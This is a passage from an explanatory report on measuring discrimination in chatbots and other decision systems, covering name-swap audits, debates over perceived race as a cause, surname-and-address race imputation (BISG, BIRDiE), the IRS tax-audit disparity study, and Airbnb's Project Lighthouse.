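Chatbot auditors can easily overlook the variation between names because repeating runs costs little. If the auditor with one pair ignored this variation, she would calculate a standard error of only $71, which would be correct for the difference between Emily and Lakisha but twenty times too small for a claim about white and Black names in general. Auditors should also report the results for each name, so that readers can see whether one or two names produced most of the gap.

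### Perceived race as the treatment

Even an auditor with well-matched names faces the objection that changing a résumé doesn't change anyone's race. US courts often describe discrimination as though a change of race were easy to imagine. Phenomenal World (2019) quotes *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corp.*, in which the court asked what the employer would have done if the worker's race had been different "and everything else had been the same". The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that an attribute like race can't be a cause in an experiment, because a person whose race changed would no longer be the same unit. A Black applicant who had been white from birth might have gone to a different school or never applied for the job.

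The legal scholar James Greiner and the statistician Donald Rubin proposed a way around this in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011). Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, sets out their argument in detail before attacking it. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A causal effect is the difference between what would happen to the same unit under two treatments that someone could in principle apply.
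2. Nobody can change an applicant's race when the employer opens the file.
3. The employer acts on the race he perceives, and someone could change that perception.
4. A researcher can therefore treat the employer as the unit and perceived race as the treatment, which begins when he first perceives it.
5. Anything that happened before that moment, such as the applicant's schooling, is not an effect of the treatment, so the researcher can hold it constant.

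The moment of perception matters because a researcher should not hold constant anything the perception may have influenced. In *United States v. Johnson* (2015), an expert for the Justice Department analyzed 20,059 traffic-stop forms from a North Carolina county to see whether deputies treated Latino drivers worse after stopping them. The judge faulted him for leaving out factors such as the driver's attitude toward the deputy. But a deputy's treatment of a driver he perceived as Latino could have affected the driver's attitude, or how the deputy described it. On Greiner and Rubin's approach, adjusting for attitude might hide the discrimination the expert was looking for.

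Their approach also ignores any disadvantage that arose before the encounter. They write that it depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". A chatbot that adds ten percent to everyone's current pay would pass, even if earlier discrimination is why women's pay is lower. Ignoring earlier disadvantage is reasonable when estimating disparate treatment, but it leaves out disparate impact.

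An auditor controls the name but not what the employer perceives. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, therefore prefer to call the treatment a signal of race. Gaddis's figures support them, since only about 60% of readers perceive the intended race when an auditor assigns Black names that educated mothers favor.

### Race as a bundle

Sen and Wasow propose treating race as a composite of many elements, including a person's name, neighborhood and dialect, rather than as a single biological essence, which no experiment could vary. Some of these elements are much easier to change than others, and an experimenter can vary one of those while leaving the rest alone. She then estimates the effect of that element, which Sen and Wasow count as an effect of part of race.

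This suits chatbot research fairly well. In the notation used earlier, the name is N and dialect is one of the other cues, C. Swapping names and swapping dialects therefore test different parts of the bundle, and neither result shows the effect of the whole bundle.

In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, the philosopher Weinberger (2023) objects that the bundle view doesn't explain why auditors choose the names they do. Replacing Emily with Anne also changes a name, but nobody would call the result an effect of race. A name matters to the experiment because it carries information about race, so he considers it a proxy for race and not a part of it.

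Kohler-Hausmann objects instead that the metaphor suggests each stick has the same effect regardless of the others, when an element may have its effect only because of the bundle it belongs to. Suppose a woman's name lowers a chatbot's salary figure by $500 and a mention of childcare lowers it by $500, but the two together lower it by $3,000. The name then lowers the figure by $500 in a conversation that doesn't mention childcare and by $2,500 in one that does. An auditor can test for this by trying every combination of the two cues. If she varies only the name, her result applies to conversations like the ones she used.

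### The argument that race cannot be isolated

Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, rejects the assumption that an experimenter can present two candidates who are identical except for race. Her argument has five steps:

1. Racial categories are not biological. Slavery, segregation, immigration law and other practices created them and gave them their meaning.
2. A name or a skin color signals race only to people who know those meanings.
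3. The same meanings affect how people interpret everything else about a candidate.
4. Two résumés with identical entries under different names therefore don't present the reader with candidates who are the same apart from race.
5. So an audit can't isolate the effect of race alone, because there is no such thing to isolate.

Kohler-Hausmann illustrates the third step with a high-school diploma. Segregation and neglect have left many Black neighborhoods with worse schools, so an employer may take the same diploma as evidence of a weaker education when the applicant is Black. The auditor could give the Black applicant a diploma from a well-known white school, but the employer might then make other assumptions. She doesn't think any choice here is neutral.

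Kohler-Hausmann argues that if an auditor removed all these associations to isolate race, only a bare physical mark, like freckles, would remain. Some employers may dislike freckles, but society has no special reason to forbid that. It forbids racial discrimination because of the history and meanings that the auditor would have removed.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, develop the argument, having criticized causal definitions of discrimination together in a 2020 paper. Take a prosecutor who reads the files of two men with no prior arrests, one Black and one white. Researchers usually describe the effect of perceived race as

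- E[Y(b, x) − Y(w, x)]

where b and w are the perceived races, x is the arrest record and Y is the decision to charge. This notation treats race and record as separate inputs. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the prosecutor sees something closer to "a Black man with no arrests" and "a white man with no arrests", so in effect they write

- E[Y(b, bx) − Y(w, wx)]

If the prosecutor believes that Black men face a higher risk of arrest, a clean record will seem more unusual for the Black man than for the white man, even though their records are identical. Similarly, if both files list an arrest in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighborhood of Brooklyn, the white man will seem out of place.

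Psychologists have found effects of this kind. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite research in which people were more likely to see a shove as violent when a Black man did it, and a study in which people more often classified someone as white if he wore high-status clothes. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that better credentials helped Black applicants less than white applicants. This is consistent with employers reading the same credentials differently, though it has other possible explanations.

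The argument creates a problem for information equivalence. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that researchers often want to measure the full effect of perceiving race and also to remove beliefs about class. If those beliefs are part of perceiving race, removing them removes part of the effect.

Whether this happens depends on where the belief about class comes from. Suppose 60% of white mothers and 45% of Black mothers in a city have some college education. An employer who learns only that an applicant is Black rather than white would lower his estimate of the chance that the applicant's mother went to college from 60% to 45%. If he then learns that the applicant is called DaQuan, he might lower it to 13%. The drop to 45% comes from the applicant's race, and an employer who rejects him on that basis engages in statistical discrimination, a form of disparate treatment. The further drop to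 13% comes from the particular name, and the employer might make a similar inference about a white applicant with a working-class name.

An auditor who pairs Jake with DaQuan includes both inferences in her estimate. If she chooses two names that imply equal education, she excludes both, and therefore some racial discrimination. To keep only the inference from race, she would need Black and white names that each imply the average background of applicants of that race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right that we can't choose between these designs on statistical grounds. Names typical of each group seem best for estimating disparate treatment, while names matched on class are better for testing whether employers object to race for reasons unrelated to class.

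### Changing the signal and leaving race alone

Weinberger accepts that an audit doesn't change anyone's race, but thinks it can still test for an effect of race. He describes the experiment with three variables, the category (race), the signal (the applicant's name) and the outcome (the employer's reply). Outside the experiment, names reliably track race, in that Black and white applicants tend to have different ones. The auditor gives the application the name it would have had if the applicant's race were different, and keeps everything else in it fixed. Because the employer treats the name as information about race, a change in the reply shows that race affects the outcome through the name.

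He compares this to testing whether buyers pay more for a painting because it is authentic. An original is worth more than a near-perfect copy by social convention. An experimenter can't turn a forgery into an original, but she can list an original as a forgery and see whether the offers fall. Buyers would be responding to the listing, but only because they care about authenticity.

Weinberger also uses one of Kohler-Hausmann's examples to argue against her. In Kohler-Hausmann's imagined society, Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the sidewalk to let them pass. An observer who thought that people were deferring to capes would have misunderstood the society. Weinberger agrees, but says that putting a cape on a commoner is still a good way to find out whether people treat Royals differently on sidewalks. The test can do this without explaining what a Royal is or why the deference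 is wrong.

This reply shows that a category can be socially constructed and still have effects that an experiment can detect. It doesn't show that an audit separates race from everything associated with it, and Weinberger admits that his account gives no way to separate race from class. He also agrees that someone has to decide, on social and moral grounds, which paths of influence count as discrimination. For example, if earlier discrimination kept an applicant from getting a qualification, race affects her chances even with an employer who looks only at qualifications, but many people would not say that this employer had discriminated. Computer scientists who study path-specific effects face the same decision. They trace the influence of race along each path of a causal diagram and keep only the effects along paths they consider fair, as a second Phenomenal World essay (2019) describes.

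Changing the signals of a person's identity works less well when there are many of them. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics commissioned a play in which actors of the opposite sex copied Hillary Clinton's and Donald Trump's words and gestures. Many in the audience reacted worse to the male Clinton than they had to the original, and wondered why he smiled so much. This doesn't prove that viewers of the real debate had ignored Clinton's sex, since people judge a smile differently in men and women. A fairer test might have the male actor smile less, but then the director would have to decide which other gestures to change. A résumé or a one-line question to a chatbot contains few such signals, but the months of conversation that some chatbots remember contain many, as the debate did.

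Weinberger is sympathetic to the view that racial discrimination requires an accurate perception of race. On this view, a white applicant has not suffered racial discrimination if an employer rejects him after mistaking him for Black. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite scholars who think he has, because the employer acted on the same harmful meanings as if the perception had been accurate. Chatbots often guess users' groups wrongly, so the choice between these views affects how many users an auditor would count as victims. It doesn't affect the result of a name swap, which records how the chatbot responds to the signal, whoever the user is.

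### What survives if the critics are right

Kohler-Hausmann's argument doesn't undermine the experimental result, because that result doesn't depend on any theory of race. If researchers assigned names to the résumés at random, and the callback rates differ by more than chance can explain, then the names changed the replies.

The conclusion that employers discriminated can also hold, but it needs a moral premise. Kohler-Hausmann thinks audits are persuasive because most people already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response, whatever their race. She and Hu say they don't dispute the moral conclusions drawn from much of this work, including the experiments by Bertrand and Mullainathan and by Kline and colleagues.

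The premise is less secure in other cases. Kohler-Hausmann imagines a man and a woman who apply for jobs with identical résumés, both wearing identical skirts. If employers prefer the woman, people will disagree about whether that is sex discrimination, because they disagree about whether employers should expect men and women to dress differently. Similarly, two nurses with the same experience and the same offer should presumably get the same salary figure from a chatbot, but a user who asks which cancer screenings to get may need an answer that depends on sex. An auditor has to say which requests deserve the same answer for every user before she can call a difference in answers discrimination.

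An auditor could report how much of a gap disappears when she uses names that imply the same social class, but she couldn't attribute the rest of the gap to race alone.

A finding of no difference also becomes harder to interpret. Suppose a prosecutor charges Black and white men at the same rate when they have the same number of prior arrests, so swapping the names on their files would show no difference. If police arrest Black men more readily for the same conduct, two arrests are weaker evidence against a Black man than against a white one, and treating the two records alike may be unfair to him.

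## Estimating a group gap from probable group membership

A name swap shows how a decision responds to a name, but not how different groups fare. To measure that, an analyst needs real outcomes and some idea of who belongs to which group. Group membership often isn't recorded, sometimes because the law forbids asking. US lenders generally may not ask applicants for credit cards or car loans about their race, even though they must not discriminate by race. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't ask taxpayers about race, and most states don't ask voters, but lenders, the IRS and states all have people's names and addresses.

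### From surname and address to a probability

The usual way to estimate someone's probable race from their name and address is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Health researchers developed it in the late 2000s to study disparities in care. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, then used it to support a case against the auto lender Ally Bank that ended in a $98 million settlement (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, 2019). *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) applies BISG to voters in Los Angeles and reports that researchers have also used it to study policing and evictions.

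Let A be a person's group, s the surname and g the place of residence. Bayes' rule gives

- P(A | s, g) = P(A | s) × P(g | A, s) ÷ P(g | s)

The last term is the same for every group, so it only scales the probabilities to add up to one. The Census Bureau publishes the racial makeup of common surnames, which supplies P(A | s). But no public table shows where Black people called Washington live, as opposed to Black people in general. BISG therefore assumes that surname and place are independent within each group: once we know that someone is Black, her surname tells us nothing more about where she lives. P(g | A, s) then becomes P(g | A), which leaves

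- P(A | s, g) ∝ P(A | s) × P(g | A)

The probability that a person belongs to a group is proportional to the group's share of people with the person's surname, multiplied by the share of the group that lives in the same place as the person.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two groups and that 80% of people who share a surname with Jordan Washington, the fictional software writer from earlier, are Black and 20% are white. Her suburb is home to 1 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 6 in every 100,000 white Americans. The products are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for Black and 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 for white, so the probability that she is Black is 0.8 ÷ 2.0, or 40%. If she moved to a neighborhood home to 9 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans, that probability would rise to 97%.

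The share of a group that lives in a place is easily confused with the share of the place that belongs to the group. If the country had 40 million Black and 200 million white residents, Jordan's suburb would have 400 Black residents and 12,000 white ones, so it would be about 3% Black. An analyst who multiplied by the suburb's makeup, rather than by the share of each group living there, would put Jordan's probability of being Black at 12%. That is too low because the surname table already reflects the smaller national number of Black people, and using the suburb's makeup counts it again.

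The independence assumption is never exactly true. Relatives who share a surname often live near each other, and the groups are so broad that surnames can still help predict where people live within them. For example, an Asian American called Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States, as McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*. BISG also needs census tables that fit the people in the records. A chatbot's users aren't a random sample of Americans, so the tables may fit them badly.

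### How good the probabilities are

Several southern states ask voters for their race, which lets researchers check BISG's estimates. The group BISG rates most likely is correct for about 85% of voters in Florida, according to *STRATA* (2025), and about 80% in North Carolina, according to McCartan and colleagues. Using a voter's census block instead of just the county improved the North Carolina figure by only three points.

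A common variant, BIFSG, also multiplies by the share of each group that has the person's first name. Researchers disagree about how much this helps. *ℓBISG* (2026), which tests a version of the method built from separate name lists for each group, found that first names improved the estimates for voters in Florida and North Carolina. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) checked the variants against a company's survey of its members and found that first names added almost nothing, while location mattered for small groups that live close together. That survey is a weaker test than the voter files because members chose whether to answer it.

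A method can be accurate overall but often wrong for particular people. Many American women take their husband's surname, so when a woman marries a man of another race, her surname may be evidence of his race rather than hers. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, measured the effect in six states with more than 38 million voters. BIFSG correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men but 79.0% of Hispanic women. North Carolina's files also include the earlier surnames of women who changed theirs. Among Hispanic women who lived with a man of another race and shared his surname, BIFSG correctly classified 10.9% using their current surnames and 50.6% using their earlier ones.

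To estimate a gap, though, an analyst mainly needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 40% of the people assigned a 40% probability belong to the group. Calibrated probabilities can still leave every individual's membership uncertain. Even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee a correct estimate of the gap.

### Assigning people or weighting them

An analyst can assign each person to the likeliest group and then compare the groups' averages. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, call this the threshold estimator, because the analyst may also require the probability to pass a threshold such as 80% and drop everyone who falls short. They propose a weighted estimator instead, in which each person counts toward every group in proportion to the probability of belonging to it. If Z stands for the proxy (here surname and place) and Y for the outcome, then

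- weighted mean for group u = Σ P(A = u | Z) × Y ÷ Σ P(A = u | Z)

where the sums run over everyone in the records. At a threshold of 50%, Jordan's salary figure would count entirely toward the white average. Under weighting it counts as four-tenths of a Black user's figure and six-tenths of a white user's.

Chen and colleagues use an invented lender to show how assigning each applicant to their most likely group can exaggerate a gap. A rich neighborhood has 70 white and 30 Black applicants (groups a and b in the paper), and a poor one has 30 white and 70 Black. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighborhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who knows only the neighborhoods would label everyone in the rich one white and everyone in the poor one Black, and would report a gap of 100 points. Weighting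 each applicant by their probability of belonging to each group gives the correct gap of 40 points.

Assigning each user to a group can also shrink the measured gap, because each labeled group includes people from the other. High overall accuracy doesn't prevent this when one group is small. Suppose a group makes up 5% of users, and the analyst correctly labels 80% of its members and 97% of everyone else. More than 96% of the labels are right, but only 58% of the people labeled as members of the small group belong to it. If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, a true gap of 10 points would appear as less than 6 points.

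Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) show in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that the same mixing occurs when an analyst uses the assigned race as a category in a regression. Fair-lending analysts often do this, and insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have considered it. The researchers took North Carolina voters who had reported their race and matched them with typical car insurance premiums in their ZIP codes. The errors in assigned race varied with the ZIP code's racial makeup and wealth, and were still correlated with premiums after the regression's controls. As a result, the regression understated some gaps and overstated others, so an analyst can't correct the estimates by assuming that a proxy always understates the gap.

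The choice of threshold also affects the estimate. Chen and colleagues used location alone as a proxy for race in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had reported their race. Assignment overstated the gaps in approval. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement and raised the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%. Weighting understated the gaps.

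### The error in the weighted estimate

The error in weighting has a simple formula. Chen and colleagues prove that, as the number of records grows,

- weighted mean for group u − true mean for group u → −E[Cov(1{A = u}, Y | Z)] ÷ P(A = u)

Here 1{A = u} equals one for members of the group and zero for everyone else. The covariance is negative if members do worse than other people with the same proxy value, and positive if they do better. The formula averages this covariance over the values of the proxy and divides by the group's share of the population. If a fraction p of the people with some proxy value belong to the group, and their average outcome minus that of the others is d, the covariance at that value is p(1 − p)d.

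Suppose a platform's users have two equally common types of name. Black people make up 80% of users with the first type and 20% of users with the second, so half of all users are Black. Black users succeed at some task 60% of the time and other users 70% of the time, whatever their names, so the true gap is 10 points. Within each name type, the covariance between being Black and succeeding is 0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.10) = −0.016. Dividing by the Black share of 0.5 and reversing the sign gives an error of +3.2 points, so the weighted mean for Black users is 63.2%. For other users the error is −3.2 points, so their weighted mean is 66.8% and the estimated gap is only 3.6 points.

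We can check this without the formula. The success rate is 62% for the first name type (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 70) and 68% for the second. The weighted mean for Black users is 0.8 × 62 + 0.2 × 68, which is also 63.2%. Weighting assigns the same racial probabilities to Black and white users who have the same type of name, so the estimate leaves out any difference in success between them.

Now suppose that success depends only on the name type, with a rate of 60% for the first and 70% for the second. Black users then succeed 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = 62% of the time and others 68%, so the true gap is 6 points. The covariance is zero for both name types, so the weighted estimate is also exactly 6 points.

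| What success depends on | True gap | Weighted estimate | Estimate from likeliest group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group | 10 points | 3.6 points | 6 points |
| Name type | 6 points | 6 points | 10 points |

Weighting is therefore correct when people with the same proxy have the same average outcome whatever their group. This holds for an automated decision if the proxy includes everything the algorithm uses. A lender's analyst might come close to this because the algorithm has a short list of inputs. It is much harder with chatbot logs, because the answer can also depend on dialect, hobbies, current pay and anything else in the conversation. Black and white users who share a surname and a ZIP code may differ in all of these. To meet the condition, the analyst would need the probability of each group given the whole conversation, which census tables don't provide.

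Weighting understates the gap, even with more data, when a disadvantaged group does worse than other people with the same names and addresses. It overstates the gap when the group does better than they do. In a second example from Chen and colleagues, a lender favors Black applicants within each neighborhood but approves more people in the rich one. The true gap is 10 points, but the weighted estimate is about 18 points.

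### What the records can rule out

The analyst in the name-type example would see only the success rates for the two name types, 62% and 68%. Those rates fit a 10-point gap between groups if group matters, but they fit a 3.6-point gap equally well if success depends on name type alone. Kallus and colleagues prove that, unless the proxy perfectly predicts either the group or the outcome, the same data are compatible with different gaps, however many records there are.

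They propose reporting the whole range of compatible gaps. If a fraction p of people with some proxy value belong to the group and a fraction q succeed, the fraction who do both must lie between

- max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q)

For the first name type, with p = 0.8 and q = 0.62, the share of users who are both Black and successful is between 0.42 and 0.62. For the second, with p = 0.2 and q = 0.68, it is between 0 and 0.20. Adding these bounds puts Black users' true success rate between 42% and 82%. The overall rate is 65%, so the rate for other users would be 88% if Black users' rate were 42%, and 48% if it were 82%. The gap could be anywhere from 46 points in favor of other users to 34 points in favor of Black users.

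Real data can be just as uninformative. Kallus and colleagues calculated such ranges for mortgage approvals, using county and income as proxies because the public records contain no names. Every range comparing one race with the rest included the true gap, which they knew from applicants' self-reported race, but also included zero. They got a more informative range for a formula that doses warfarin, a blood thinner, using as proxies genes that affect the right dose and are strongly associated with race. That range showed that the formula was less likely to recommend a high dose to Asian patients who needed one than to other patients who did. Surnames and addresses are rarely that informative, so analysts usually have to add an assumption to get a useful answer.

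### Solving for the gap

McCartan and colleagues assume that surname makes no difference to the outcome among people of the same group and place. For example, white voters called Smith should be as likely to be Democrats as white voters called Thomas who live nearby. Their method lets outcomes differ by group among people with the same surname and place, whereas weighting assumes they don't.

Each surname's average outcome is then a mixture of the groups' averages, and the BISG probabilities give the proportions. With B for the success rate of Black users and W for that of everyone else, the two name types give two equations:

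- 62 = 0.8B + 0.2W
- 68 = 0.2B + 0.8W

The solution is B = 60 and W = 70, a gap of 10 points, which is the true gap if the assumption holds. Real records have thousands of surnames, which give many more equations than unknowns. The researchers' model, BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), finds the group averages that fit best while keeping every estimated rate between 0 and 100%.

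They tested BIRDiE on a million North Carolina voters whose race and party they knew. The share of Black voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher than the share of white voters. Weighting by the probabilities gave an estimate of 24.1 points, assigning each voter to their most likely race gave 32.5, and BIRDiE's best version gave 48.5. All three methods used the same BISG probabilities, so the improvement came entirely from the choice of estimator.

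The new assumption fails if the decision-maker reacts to surnames. In the second case of the worked example, where success depends only on name type, the equations would give a gap of 16.7 points instead of the true 6. McCartan and colleagues therefore recommend weighting when a manager reads named applications on paper and the analyst has all the information the manager used. They recommend BIRDiE when the applications are anonymous. A chatbot that sees users' full names could violate both assumptions by reacting to the surname and to cues the analyst doesn't have. If it sees only first names, using surnames to solve for the gap is easier to defend.

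Surnames can also predict an outcome within a group even when no one reacts to them. Dasanaike found that Asian women who have the surname of a partner of another race differ politically from other Asian women. BIRDiE puts many of these women in the wrong group, which nearly doubled the estimated gap in party registration between Asian men and women. Using maiden names where the files showed them, or ignoring married surnames, removed much of the error. In a national replication of an earlier study of turnout, such a correction more than tripled the estimated gap between Asian men and women. A study of chatbot answers by race and sex together would face the same problem.

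### Who gets audited

The largest application of these methods is a study of tax audits. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues analyzed about 148 million US tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited roughly 780,000. They used BIFSG to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. Weighting by that probability gave an audit rate of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points.

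They also fitted a straight line relating audits to the probability of being Black, and used its slope as a second estimate of the gap. In the worked example, the success rate falls by 6 points as the probability of being Black rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the estimated gap is 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 points, the same as from the two equations. For audits, the slope gave an estimated gap of 1.34 points.

With D for the true gap, b for the estimated probability, B now for whether the taxpayer is Black and Y for whether the IRS audited the return, the two estimates approach

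- weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] ÷ Var(B)
- slope estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] ÷ Var(b)

If both covariances are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the slope is too high, so the true gap lies between them. The first is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability. This could happen because marriage rates differ by race, and names and addresses capture that only partly. The second is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher probability are audited more often. For example, distinctively Black names and neighborhoods may be associated with lower income, and the IRS audits some low-income taxpayers more often.

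Elzayn and colleagues checked both conditions by matching about 2.5 million tax records to North Carolina voters who had reported their race. Both covariances were positive, and voter files from six other states gave similar results. The true gap is therefore probably between 0.81 and 1.34 points, so the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The ranges that Kallus and colleagues recommend need neither condition, but they could not show which group faced more audits.

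The result for all taxpayers is convincing because the researchers tested the conditions on people whose race they knew, and because probabilities based on location alone gave similar answers. The result is less secure for some subgroups. Among taxpayers who didn't claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers, the researchers couldn't confirm the second condition, and the true gap in the North Carolina sample was slightly above the slope estimate that should have been its upper limit.

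### A gap without a cause

Elzayn and colleagues think disparate treatment is an unlikely explanation because the IRS doesn't know taxpayers' race and uses an automated process to select most of the tax credit claims it audits. Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the gap. Most of the gap came from the IRS auditing Black claimants more often than other claimants.

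The estimate of the gap didn't explain its cause, so the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers to simulate other ways of selecting returns. Selecting for overclaimed credits, the stated purpose of the IRS's main program for these returns, picked Black taxpayers at higher rates than others, while selecting for the most unpaid tax of any kind picked them at lower rates. This is because the people who hid the most income were disproportionately not Black. The IRS's policy on which errors to look for had produced much of the gap, though it made no reference to race.

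An analyst who found a gap between the salaries a chatbot recommends to women and men would be in the same position. The chatbot might be reacting to women's names, or only to their current pay.

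## How platforms measure gaps without keeping each user's race

Airbnb is one of the few companies whose racial gaps have been studied with both a correspondence audit and the company's own records. Economists ran the audit on Airbnb hosts in 2015 and found a gap of 8 percentage points. The company later built a system to measure gaps in its booking records without keeping any guest's race, and it found a gap of 2.7 points for 2021.

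### The experiment on Airbnb's hosts

For *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* (2017), Edelman, Luca and Svirsky created 20 guest accounts that were identical except for the name. Ten had distinctively Black names and ten had distinctively white names, all from Bertrand and Mullainathan's list. The accounts had no photos or reviews. In July 2015, the researchers used them to message about 6,400 hosts in Baltimore, Dallas, Los Angeles, St. Louis and Washington, asking whether a property was free on a weekend about eight weeks later. Each host received one message from a randomly chosen account, so the design was unpaired.

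Hosts accepted about 50% of guests with white names and 42% of those with Black names, and the standard error of the gap was about 2 points. Nearly all of the gap came from outright refusals. Hosts turned down 28% of guests with Black names and 21% of those with white names, but ignored just under 14% of each group. It is therefore unlikely that the gap arose because hosts mistook more of the guests with Black names for spam.

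No single name produced the result. Hosts accepted Tamika Williams, the most successful Black woman's name, 47% of the time and Kristen Sullivan, the least successful white woman's name, 48% of the time. The acceptance rates for Black and white men's names didn't overlap either. But the two sets of names may also suggest different social classes, and Edelman and colleagues concede that "race and socioeconomic status gap" might describe their finding better.

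The gap was about the same for cheap and expensive listings, and for hosts who did and didn't share their home with guests. It was smaller, about 4 points, among the 29% of hosts who had a recent review from a Black guest. That estimate has a standard error of 3 points, so it is compatible with a gap of several points, and Edelman and colleagues go too far when they write that discrimination disappears among these hosts.

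The researchers had planned to collect about 10,000 responses, but Airbnb shut down their accounts. On the day the journal accepted their paper, Airbnb announced changes that included a push for Instant Book, which lets guests book without the host's approval. Airbnb refused at the time to hide guests' names and photos before booking. Since 2018, hosts have seen a guest's photo only after accepting the reservation.

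### How Project Lighthouse works

Airbnb launched its own measurement system, Project Lighthouse, in 2020. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) explains the design. The system measures perceived race because that is what hosts act on. Airbnb's preliminary research had found BISG too inaccurate for the purpose.

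Someone therefore has to look at each guest's name and photo, and the answer has to be joined to the guest's booking record without letting anyone at Airbnb look up that guest's race. The system does this in seven steps:

1. An Airbnb analyst counts how many of each guest's requests hosts accepted and rejected.
2. Software coarsens these counts until at least k guests share every combination, and drops guests who are too unusual to fit. Data with this property are called k-anonymous.
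3. The software gives each remaining guest a random number and discards the link between that number and the account.
4. It puts the random numbers, first names and photos in a separate file, encrypted so that only an outside research partner can open it.
5. People at the partner, who may not use software for this, assign each guest a perceived race. They send back the random numbers and the labels, without names or photos.
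6. Airbnb's software joins the labels to the coarsened counts, changes a few labels for reasons explained below, and removes the random numbers. It then deletes the files that it exchanged with the partner.
7. Airbnb's anti-discrimination team calculates the gap from what is left, which the system deletes after 30 days.

Basu and colleagues illustrate the process with five guests and k = 2.

| Guest | Accepted, rejected | After coarsening | Partner's label | Stored label |
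| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1.5 | white | white |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 1.5 | white | Black |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | white | white |
| 4 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | Black | Black |
| 5 | 11, 1 | dropped | none | none |

Guests 1 and 2 differ only in their rejections, so the software gives both the average, 1.5. Guest 5 would be easy to recognize from 11 acceptances, so the software drops that row. If an employee with access to the ordinary booking records tries to find out guest 3's race, she finds two matching rows with different labels and can't tell which is guest 3's.

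Coarsening alone would not protect guests 1 and 2, because the partner labeled both of them white. The employee would learn guest 1's perceived race without knowing which row was guest 1's. The software therefore changes one of the two labels at random to satisfy p-sensitivity, the rule that every set of matching rows must contain at least p different labels. Airbnb uses p = 2.

The team ends up with a table of coarsened counts and labels that contains no names, photos or account numbers. An employee could still use it to guess a guest's race. If four of five matching rows are labeled "white", the employee can be 80% confident that any one of those guests is white. Basu and colleagues aimed only to prevent anyone from learning the race of large numbers of people with certainty, since anyone who wants to guess a few guests' race can look at their photos. They thought it unlikely that a dishonest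 member of Airbnb's team would alter the software to save the link to accounts. They considered it much more likely that someone at the partner would match profile photos to public ones, and they were working on ways to obscure faces.

### What anonymity costs

Airbnb wanted the system mainly for A/B tests, in which it randomly gives some hosts a new version of a feature and compares the results. Basu and colleagues simulated these tests, with 400,000 requests each, for a feature that narrows the acceptance gap by one point.

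| k | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no coarsening) | 0.99 points | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.97 points | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.89 points | 0.64 |

The estimates shrink as k grows, probably because averaging blends the records of guests from different groups. Changed labels can't explain much of the shrinkage, since in most simulations with k of 5 or more, fewer than 1% of guests were in a set where everyone had the same label. Airbnb chose k = 5, which shrinks the estimates very little.

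Ordinary sampling noise is a much bigger obstacle. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the change is about 1.4 points or more. If a feature narrowed the gap by half a point, detecting that would take roughly three million requests.

Airbnb has since replaced these custom simulations with a quicker check. *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes three main scores, each between 0 and 1, that compare every column of data before and after coarsening. One is the correlation between the two versions. For the guests in the example, it is 1.00 for acceptances but only 0.58 for rejections, because averaging erased the difference between guests 1 and 2. The scores don't require race labels, so the team can check whether the coarsened data will be good enough before sending anyone's photo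 to the partner.

### The gap in Airbnb's records

Airbnb publishes a booking success rate, the share of US reservation attempts that are confirmed after the guest clicks "Reserve". It calculated the 2021 rates from a random sample of 750,000 attempts, and its *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) added the rates for 2023.

| Perceived race | 2021 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
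| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Gap | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |

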